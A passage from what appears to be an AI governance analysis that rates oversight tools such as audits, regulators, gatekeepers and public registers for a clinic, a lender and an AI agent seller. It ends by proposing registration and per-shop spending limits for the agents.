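| Modification rules | Poor: it rarely modifies a model | Fair: they matter if it trains a model on its own loan records | Fair: it can change an agent a lot without any training |
| Audits | Poor: the seller should have the product audited once for all clinics | Good: its records show whom it rejected | Fair: it can afford a standard check, but its product changes often |
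| Industry bodies | Fair: medical bodies can set standards, but may not know the software | Fair: they can share tests, but lenders already have a regulator | Fair: one could write good tests, but nobody has to join |
| Gatekeepers | Fair: a health-records company could refuse to connect untested products | Fair: a vendor can fix its model for every lender, but also profits from selling it | Good: banks and model suppliers can cut it off |
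| Sector regulators | Good: they can reach the doctors' licences | Good: they already examine lending | Poor: it doesn't have one |
| Public register with a displayed number | Fair: most useful for the products it buys | Fair: it is already on a register | Good: customers and app stores can check it |

Audits score higher for the lender than for the clinic because lending decisions have countable results. An auditor can compare rejection rates across groups and see which borrowers later defaulted. The lender would still have an incentive to hide a bad result, so the audit should go to its regulator whether or not it is published.

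The agent seller needs the most new arrangements. A supervisor could start by requiring it to register, state what its agents are allowed to do and provide a test account. The banks that process its payments could then refuse unregistered agents and limit what each agent can spend per day until the seller passes a test. A limit of $1,000 per shop would cap the worst day's loss across 300 shops at $300,000, however badly the model behaved. Like the weight limit on an ultralight aircraft, the spending limit would reduce the damage from a failure even if nobody understood its cause.
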